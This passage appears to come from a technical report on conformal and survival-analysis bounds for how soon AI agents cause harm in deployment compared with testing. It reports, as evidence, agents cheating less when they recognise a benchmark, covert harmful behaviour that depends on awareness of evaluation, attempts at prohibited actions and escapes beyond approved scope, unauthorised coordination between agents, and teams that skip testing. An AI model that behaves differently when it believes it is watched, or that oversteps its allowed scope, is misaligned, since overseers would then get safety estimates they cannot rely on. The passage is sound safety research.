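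Other evidence points the other way. In a talk summarised in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that removing a model's awareness of evaluation increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness decreased it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in which adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%.

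If those rates were the shares of runs with harm before the bound, 7% in testing and 34% in deployment, the hazard would be about 5.7 times higher in deployment. A bound with exactly 90% coverage in testing would then have about 55% coverage in deployment. The experiment measured cheating in a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Both conditions were tests, so neither rate describes real use.

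An agent's suspicion that it is being tested cannot serve as an ordinary covariate because it arises after the run starts. Even if a developer could use it, testing and deployment would overlap poorly. If an agent voiced suspicion in 96% of 1,000 calibration runs and never in deployment, only 40 runs would receive any weight. Those 40 might not be typical of deployment, since an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it. Testers can make their environments more realistic, but they can't confirm from the agent's silence that they have succeeded.

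### From single agents to teams

Companies increasingly deploy several agents on one task, but most safety evaluations test one agent at a time. Of the 102 evaluations Bouke audited, 85 used a single agent.

Some extra risk comes simply from having more agents. If each of N agents has a probability F of causing harm within its step budget, and their runs are independent, at least one causes harm with probability $1 - (1 - F)^N$. For nine agents and F = 2%, this is 16.6%. An exact 90% bound for each agent holds for all nine with probability $0.9^9$, or 39%. But agents that share a model and an environment are unlikely to be independent. Bouke notes that with dependence, the probability that at least one causes harm can be anywhere from F to NF, which is 2% to 18% here.

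Working in a team can also change how each agent behaves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams of nine on the same tasks, all running on the same model. In each team, a manager split the work among eight programmers who could not message one another. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping average costs below a limit, but no program could do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

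| Model | Team's safety score minus single agent's, sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Opus 4.1 | about −5 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 point |

On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at −3 points, while the other four lost between 12 and 17 points. The two tasks' scores measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable, but the change in ranking shows that a developer can't measure a model's team effect on one task and apply it to another. A single hazard ratio for "team instead of single agent" would probably be equally unreliable.

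Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they discovered fewer harmful results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across the five models, but the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for these behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

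How a team is organised also matters. Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification. "Works in a team" is therefore too coarse a covariate, and a developer should test the team as it will be organised in deployment.

The experiments scored finished programs, so they contain no information about time to harm. They covered only Anthropic's models, with about 30 runs for a typical combination of model and team design. They are still good evidence that an agent's behaviour on a task can change even when the model and the task stay the same.

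### Model updates

A new version of the model can change the harm mechanism even if the tasks and tools stay the same. If the developer records the version, an update is an overlap failure, because every calibration run used the old model and there are no runs of the new one to weight. The bound should then be zero until the developer has tested the new version. If a supplier changes the model without notice, the update is an unrecorded mechanism shift, and the developer keeps using the old bound.

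Rerunning the old test suite may not be enough to correct for a change in the harm mechanism. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* includes results for both Fable 5.2 and the previous version, Fable 5.1, in the same environment.

| | Cheating without the added line | Cheating with the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The update cut cheating to about an eighth of its former rate when the prompt included the line, but only to three-fifths without it. The line hardly affected Fable 5.1, so testing that version with and without the line would not have warned a developer that the new version would respond so differently.

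Old tests may also lack the situations in which a new model misbehaves. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives this as one reason traditional evaluations can leave developers surprised after release. Its method takes de-identified conversations from a recent deployment and simulates how the candidate model would respond in them. This helps with covariate shift and overlap, because the test tasks are close to the real ones and the data include runs of the candidate model itself. It reduces the risk of a mechanism shift only to the extent that the model behaves in the simulation as it would in real use.

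### The agent's attempts and the environment's response

Bouke offers a way to locate a change in the harm mechanism. The model concerns escapes, meaning actions that take effect outside the scope an operator has approved. Among runs still in progress at step t, the escape hazard is

$$e_t = a_t\, b_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the probability that the agent attempts such an action and $b_t$ is the probability that the environment lets an attempt take effect. Bouke calls these the attempt disposition and the boundary yield. A new model or a recognised test mainly changes a. Wider permissions mainly change b.

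If a test environment blocks nine in ten attempts and the deployment environment blocks only half, b rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the escape hazard is five times higher, even though the agent is no more inclined to overstep. A bound with exactly 90% coverage in testing would then have about 59% coverage in deployment, or somewhat more if many runs finish early.

A tester who records blocked attempts can see this risk in advance. Bouke cites an evaluation in which one model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. If nothing had blocked the attempts, 23 runs would have produced a prohibited effect instead of 3, assuming the looser environment did not change the agent's behaviour before its first attempt.

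That proviso matters because, as Bouke warns, the formula does not separate the causes. An agent may make more attempts where it sees more opportunities, or fewer after being blocked, and the chance that an attempt succeeds depends on which action the agent chooses. Multiplying a from one environment by b from another therefore gives only a rough forecast.

Harm can also become more common when neither a nor b changes, because agents take longer to finish. With constant hazards, the probability of an escape within K steps is

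$$F(K) = \frac{e}{h}\left[1 - (1 - h)^K\right],$$

where h is the total probability per step that the run ends for any reason. In the earlier example of an agent with a 0.1% chance of causing harm and a 5% chance of completing its task at each step, harm occurs within 50 steps in 1.8% of runs. If deployment tasks are harder and the chance of completion falls to 1% per step, the figure rises to 3.9%.

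Impossible tasks are the extreme case, since a run on one can end only in harm, a stop or an exhausted budget. Agents may also behave differently on them. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures on one evaluation that unauthorised coordination between agents affected tasks that no model had solved at 47 times the rate of other tasks. This is a ratio between shares of tasks, not a hazard ratio, but it suggests that feasibility should be a covariate. A test suite that includes only tasks with a known solution provides no information about impossible ones.

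Few evaluations record what a developer would need to apply this model. Of the 102 in Bouke's audit, only 23 distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones, 11 of them fully. The published accounts of 90 omit whether the agent knew its budget, which can affect how it behaves. Only 26 release any step-by-step records. The most complete is a set of 840 runs that records blocked and successful attempts and separates exhausted budgets from failures, but it does not record whether agents stopped safely.

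These counts involve judgement. When a second reader checked a sample of 30 evaluations, the two readings agreed only 73% to 77% of the time on whether an evaluation distinguished blocked attempts, separated exhausted budgets or released its records. But even if every unclear answer is resolved in the evaluations' favour, none of them records everything the model requires.

Bouke also examined 22 publicly documented incidents, only one of which took place in deployment. In 20 of the 22, the environment allowed an effect outside the approved scope. The incident reports do not state how many attempts came before the successful one or how many the environment blocked, so nobody can estimate a or b from them.

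## Allowing for a changed harm mechanism, and detecting one

Test data alone cannot rule out a change in the harm mechanism. A developer who wants protection against such a change has to either assume a limit on its size or also use outcomes from deployment.

### Assuming a limit on the hazard

Suppose that for every kind of task, the deployment hazard is at most r times the test hazard, with r at least 1. Write $S_P(t \mid x)$ for the probability of no harm before time t in testing and $S_Q(t \mid x)$ for the same probability in deployment. The assumption gives $S_Q \ge S_P^{\,r}$. If the developer calibrates at a smaller miscoverage α′, coverage in deployment is

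$$\mathbb{E}[S_Q(L \mid X)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[S_P(L \mid X)^r] \;\ge\; \big(\mathbb{E}[S_P(L \mid X)]\big)^r \;\ge\; (1 - \alpha')^r,$$

where the averages are over deployment tasks and over the draw of the calibration runs. The second step is Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. To keep coverage at 1 − α, the developer sets

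$$\alpha' = 1 - (1 - \alpha)^{1/r}.$$

If time is measured in steps, the assumption has to be slightly stronger. The chance of getting through each step without harm in deployment must be at least the r-th power of that chance in testing.

The table applies this to the running example with a 90% target. The third column assumes 1,000 complete test runs, a crude model and harms spread evenly over the first 50 steps. The last column uses the original step limits, which give a long task a combined weight of 60.

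| Largest hazard ratio, r | α′ | Bound for a short task | Test runs needed for a positive bound on a long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 39 steps | 540 |
| 2 | 5.1% | 20 steps | 1,110 |
| 5 | 2.1% | 8 steps | 2,820 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4 steps | 5,670 |

The allowance wastes little. If the hazard really doubles, the 20-step bound fails in 9.8% of deployment cases, just under the permitted 10%.

It is harder to use when the effective sample size is small. With 1,000 test runs and the original limits, a new long task holds 5.7% of the total weight, so its bound is zero whenever α′ is below 5.7%. That happens at any r above about 1.8, including r = 2. With the optimised limits, a long task has a weight of 6 and can keep a positive bound up to an r of about 17. Better test design therefore also lets the developer be more cautious about the mechanism.

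The limit can differ between kinds of task. Because $1 - S^r \le r(1 - S)$, the failure rate in deployment is at most the average of $r(X)\,P(T < L(X) \mid X)$, so the developer can count each failure $r(X)$ times. The bound would fall from 39 steps to about 36 if only short tasks could have become twice as dangerous, and to about 20 if only long tasks could have, which is almost as far as if both could have.

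### Limiting the change without a hazard model

Using a single hazard ratio assumes a lot about the form of the change. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) assumes less. It reweights the calibration data for the covariate shift, which can be estimated, and limits the change in the outcome given the covariates using an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. One example is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under deployment of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's deployment probability to its test probability. The paper assumes that this divergence is at most ρ for every value of the covariates.

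The method then asks how low deployment coverage could be for a bound with test coverage β. For the KL divergence the answer is

$$g(\beta) = \min\left\{z : z \ln\frac{z}{\beta} + (1 - z)\ln\frac{1 - z}{1 - \beta} \le \rho\right\}.$$

The developer finds the β for which g(β) = 1 − α and runs the usual weighted algorithm with β as the target coverage. If the shift weights are known, coverage is at least 1 − α for any number of calibration runs. With ρ = 0.01 and a 90% target, β is 93.7%, so α′ is 6.3%.

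Ai and Ren simulated a shift with a true ρ of 0.01, using 50 covariates and 2,000 cases from each population. Unweighted and weighted conformal prediction both missed the 90% target. An older robust method, which limits the change in covariates and outcomes together, often returned infinite intervals. Their own method had almost exactly 90% coverage when they set ρ to its true value. Coverage was this close to the target because the simulated change is the worst possible one of its size, multiplying the probability of a large error by 1.59 and so turning a 6.3% failure rate into 10%. They also trained on census data from New York and predicted incomes in South Dakota, with an 80% target. Weighting alone raised coverage but left it below the target. Allowing for a changed mechanism as well brought it close to the target for a wide range of ρ.

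For agents, the extra generality makes the bound much lower. Suppose the hazard doubles and the developer caps harm times at 50 steps. The KL divergence is then (ln 2 − ½) times the probability of harm in deployment, or about 0.008 for short tasks and 0.07 for long ones. Since the limit has to hold for every kind of task, ρ must be 0.07. This gives an α′ of 2.4% and a bound of about 9 steps, compared with 20 under the hazard-ratio assumption. The bound is lower because it has to hold for every change of that size, including one that puts all the extra harm just before the bound.

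### Hidden factors

A mechanism shift often comes from something nobody recorded. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, study a medical version of this problem, in which doctors may have used unrecorded information to choose whom to treat. They assume that this information changes the odds of treatment, given the covariates, by a factor of at most Γ in either direction. They prove that the probability of any outcome given the covariates then differs by at most a factor of Γ between treated and untreated patients.

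If test runs take the place of treated patients and deployment runs take the place of untreated ones, the correct weight of a run lies between v/Γ and Γv. To cover the worst case, the algorithm gives the lowest weight to runs in which a candidate bound held, and the highest to runs in which it failed and to the new task. In simulations with a deliberately adverse hidden factor and Γ up to 5, coverage stayed at or above the target, while a method that ignored the factor had coverage below the target.

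At Γ = 2 and a 90% target, failures can make up at most 2.7% of the original weight, so the bound for a short task is about 10 steps. A long task with a weight of 60 gets a positive bound only if Γ is below about 1.4. A second procedure by Jin and colleagues uses the fact that true weights average one, which lets failures make up 5% of the weight at Γ = 2, minus an allowance for sampling error.

Choosing Γ from the shift in the hidden factor can make it far too cautious. In the earlier example, half of long test tasks and 90% of long deployment tasks let the agent delete files. Tasks without this permission are five times as common among long test tasks as among long deployment tasks, so Γ has to be 5 if nobody records the permission. But the risk of harm before step 50 on long tasks rises only from 20% to 28%, a factor of 1.4. A developer who can argue directly about the change in risk should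 do so.

The same model can also protect the censoring weights when something unrecorded affects both stopping and harm. For a combined shift and selection problem, Jin and colleagues give limits that correspond here to

$$v\left(1 + \frac{1 - G}{\Gamma G}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad v\left(1 + \frac{\Gamma(1 - G)}{G}\right).$$

At Γ = 1, both bounds equal the combined weight v/G. For a long task with G = 0.1, setting Γ = 2 changes the weight from 60 to a range of 33 to 114.

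### Who sets the limit

The test data cannot determine r, ρ or Γ, so the analyst has to choose a value. Ai and Ren suggest estimating ρ from a small sample of outcomes in the target population or, if there is no such sample, reporting the results for a range of values. Jin and colleagues summarize such a range by the smallest Γ at which a conclusion no longer holds.

An equivalent for agents is the hazard ratio above which a proposed bound would miss its target. If the weighted test estimate of the bound's failure rate is p, this break-even ratio is ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − p). In the running example it is 2 for a 20-step bound and about 4 for a 10-step bound. The developer can report this ratio without justifying any particular r, and the operator, who knows more about the deployment, can judge whether it is large enough.

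There is little evidence for that judgement. If harm followed the same pattern as cheating, experiments on test awareness and on the option to flag a task for a human would imply ratios between five and nine, so r = 2 is not obviously cautious. Records from an earlier version of the agent could help if somebody checked a random sample of its deployment runs for harm, but the old version's ratio may not apply to the new one.

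### Looking for a change in deployment

Checking deployment runs for harm removes the need to guess, but it takes many checks. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how slow detection can be, using a classifier that sorts users' requests by intent and a gate that lets through only the predictions that look reliable. The researchers turned a fraction of the confident correct predictions into errors without changing the requests, so the density ratio equals one everywhere and contains no information about the change.

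Their monitor labelled 5% of traffic and tested two signals at 40 checkpoints. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time. A monitor that tests this often needs a strict threshold at each test to avoid false alarms. After a 5% change, recalibrating on fresh labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the gate then let through only about half of the requests. After a 10% change, it could not certify any.

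These are single predictions, not agent runs, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose an operator watches randomly chosen deployment runs up to the developer's 39-step bound. If the hazard has doubled, the failure rate is 18.5% instead of 10%, and a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 95 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the change. A rise from 10% to 12.5% takes about 950 runs to detect, or about 2,200 if the operator tests at 40 checkpoints and keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

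Delay in establishing harm adds to the number of failures. Suppose the operator runs 500 tasks a day, samples 5% of them and needs two weeks to establish whether a run caused harm. The sample reaches 95 runs in about four days, but the last results arrive two weeks later. By then the agent has run about 9,000 tasks, and the bound has failed some 770 more times than the target permits.

Late reports can also hide a change completely. Suppose half of all harms take more than a month to be reported, and the operator counts every run without a report as harmless. A failure rate of 18.5% then looks like about 9% for the first month, which is below the target. The operator could weight each reported harm by one over the probability that it would have been reported by now, as censoring weights correct for short runs. This requires knowing how long harms take to be reported, and a new kind of harm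 may take longer than the old ones.

Once deployment outcomes are available, the most direct remedy is to calibrate on them. A hundred randomly chosen deployment runs, all followed to the cutoff, need no weights and reflect the current harm mechanism. They are more useful than the developer's 1,000 test runs, whose effective sample size is 28. However, any harm in these runs is real, and if a person steps in to prevent it, the operator should count the intervention as harm.

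### Updating the bound after each task

Calibrating on a fixed set of deployment runs works until the mechanism changes again. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, instead adjusts the bound after every outcome. Let $\alpha_j$ be the miscoverage at which the method calibrates for task j, and let $e_j = 1$ if harm came before the bound. Then

$$\alpha_{j+1} = \alpha_j + \eta(\alpha - e_j),$$

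where η is a step size. With α = 10% and η = 0.01, a failure lowers the level by 0.9 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.1. The two balance when one task in ten fails.

Adding up the updates over N tasks shows that the average failure rate exceeds α by exactly $(\alpha_1 - \alpha_{N+1})/(\eta N)$. The level cannot fall much below zero, because once it is negative the bound is zero and cannot fail. If the level starts at α, the excess is therefore at most (α/η + 1)/N, or 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 tasks. This limit requires no assumption about how harm arises. If every deployment run began to cause harm at its first step, the bounds would reach zero after about a dozen failures. The two-worlds argument does not apply because the method uses deployment outcomes.

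The guarantee holds only on average over the stream of tasks. A method could satisfy it by giving nine tasks in ten a bound of zero and the tenth a bound that is far too late. The update also pushes the failure rate up towards 10% if it is lower. After a long run of harmless tasks, the bounds get later until harm starts to occur before them, so an operator should cap $\alpha_j$ or the bound itself.

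### PROBE

The basic update requires knowing after each task whether the bound failed, which is impossible if the run stopped early. Lotan and colleagues address this with their PROBE method. It gives an upper bound on time to success, and the bound fails when the agent needs more steps than predicted. In their setting, an employee uses an agent for as long as they like. The organisation can then continue an unfinished run in a sandbox to find out whether the bound held, but it has the resources to do so for only some tasks.

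PROBE follows task j up to its bound with a known probability $\pi_j$. Let $O_j = 1$ if it does, and let $m_j$ be a model's estimate of the probability that the bound fails. The method replaces the unknown $e_j$ with

$$\tilde e_j = \frac{O_j e_j}{\pi_j} + m_j\left(1 - \frac{O_j}{\pi_j}\right).$$

The first term is an ordinary censoring weight. The second averages zero whatever the model predicts, so using the model cannot bias the feedback, and it makes the feedback less noisy if the predictions are good. For example, suppose $\pi_j$ is 25% and $m_j$ is 10%. A task then counts as 0.1 of a failure if PROBE does not follow it, −0.3 if PROBE follows it without a failure, and 3.7 if PROBE follows it to a failure.

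The method then sets $\alpha_j = \alpha_{\max} e^{-a_j}$ and updates

$$a_{j+1} = \max\{0,\; a_j + \eta(\tilde e_j - \alpha)\},$$

which keeps the level above zero and at or below a chosen maximum. It picks each $\pi_j$ within a budget to make the expected gap in coverage as small as possible.

Lotan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the average coverage over the stream, which holds with probability 1 − δ. One of the terms they subtract allows for sampling error. This term is about 25 percentage points with 1,000 tasks, a follow-up probability of at least 10% and δ = 5%.

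The table shows results on recorded runs of software agents, with a 90% target, ten repetitions of 1,000 tasks and a budget of 15 steps per task.

| Method | Coverage | Average upper bound | Steps assigned per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without calibration | 81.7% | 80 | 80 |
| Adaptive update with censoring weights | 84.2% | 85 | 15 |
| The same, adding one failure for each unfollowed task | 97.4% | 258 | 14 |
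| PROBE | 89.5% | 113 | 15 |

PROBE came closest to the target while using a fraction of the resources needed to follow every run. It did similarly well on a document-retrieval task. However, the "time to success" in the software data is the number of entries in a run's log, whether or not the agent solved the problem. In the retrieval data, it is the number of relevant documents for each query. The results therefore show that the calibration works on censored numbers of this kind, but not how well it predicts when an agent will succeed.

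### What rare and delayed harm would require

Lotan and colleagues suggest that their framework could also track unsafe behaviour. Part of the conversion to a lower bound on time to harm is easy, because $e_j$ becomes 1 if harm comes before the bound, and an auditor has to watch only up to the bound. But if the extra steps take place in a sandbox, the agent may recognise it, and the feedback will then reflect the sandbox's harm mechanism instead of the one in deployment.

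Rare failures make the feedback sparse. Suppose the target is 0.1% and the auditor follows one task in ten. When the bound is correct, the auditor sees about one failure per 10,000 tasks. If failures become ten times as common, the auditor still waits about 1,000 tasks to see one, by which time about ten have occurred. Because the auditor follows only one task in ten, each observed failure counts as ten. With a step size of 0.005, the simple weighted update would then lower the level by five percentage points, fifty times the target, and leave the bounds at zero for roughly the next 10,000 tasks. PROBE's exponential form would cut the level by only about 5% of its value, which is more stable but slow to respond to a real change. The allowance in its theorem would take about 60 million tasks to shrink to 0.1 percentage points, partly because the theorem does not take into account that failures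 are rare.

PROBE also assumes that each task ends before the next one arrives. The idea of late feedback is old in conformal prediction. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* describes "slow" teachers, such as local post offices that report a sorting error long after the machine has read the address, and conformal predictors that stay valid using only the labels that have arrived. Recent work extends this to changing data. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study outcomes that arrive exactly d rounds late. Their update is

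$$\alpha_{j+d} = \alpha_j + \eta(\alpha - e_j),$$

which amounts to d separate sequences that take turns. With d = 5, the level for task 6 depends on the outcome of task 1 and on nothing that happened in between.

Each sequence must adjust to a change separately, so the limit on excess failures is d times larger, at d(α/η + 1)/N. With 500 tasks a day and a two-week audit, d is 7,000. For α = 10% and η = 0.01, guaranteeing an excess of at most one percentage point takes 1,100 tasks without the delay and 7.7 million with it, or about 42 years of operation. Actual performance could be much better than this worst case.

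El Halabi and Brandt argue that the effect of a delay depends on how long past errors remain informative. In their simulations, the ratio of the delay to that period explained performance well when errors were correlated over time, but less well when the variance of the errors changed or the process switched between regimes. If an agent's supplier updates the model every month, feedback that arrives six weeks late always describes an earlier model.

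Other methods allow the delay to vary but still limit how much feedback can be outstanding. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) also splits the stream into interleaved copies, and requires the longest possible delay to be known. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) accepts outcomes up to D rounds late and discards later ones, with a guarantee that loosens as D grows. Discarding late outcomes is risky here if the slowest reports are mostly reports of harm. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) handles labels that arrive on different days, as in its data on consumer complaints, and limits the total weight of predictions still awaiting an outcome. It warns that late labels can cause overshooting, because the method issues many predictions before the effect of its last correction can be observed.

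Nobody files a report when a run causes no harm, so the run's outcome may never arrive. The operator therefore has to set an audit deadline and count a run as harmless if no harm has been found by then. The bound covers only harm found before the deadline.

A faster signal may help more than a better update rule. An agent must attempt a harmful action before carrying it out, so a lower bound on the time to the first attempt is also a lower bound on time to harm. Attempts appear in the log immediately, even when the environment blocks them. They can also be far more common than harm, as Bouke's example showed. Calibrating on attempts would give earlier bounds, but it would miss any harm that the log does not show as an attempt, such as a bug in permitted code.
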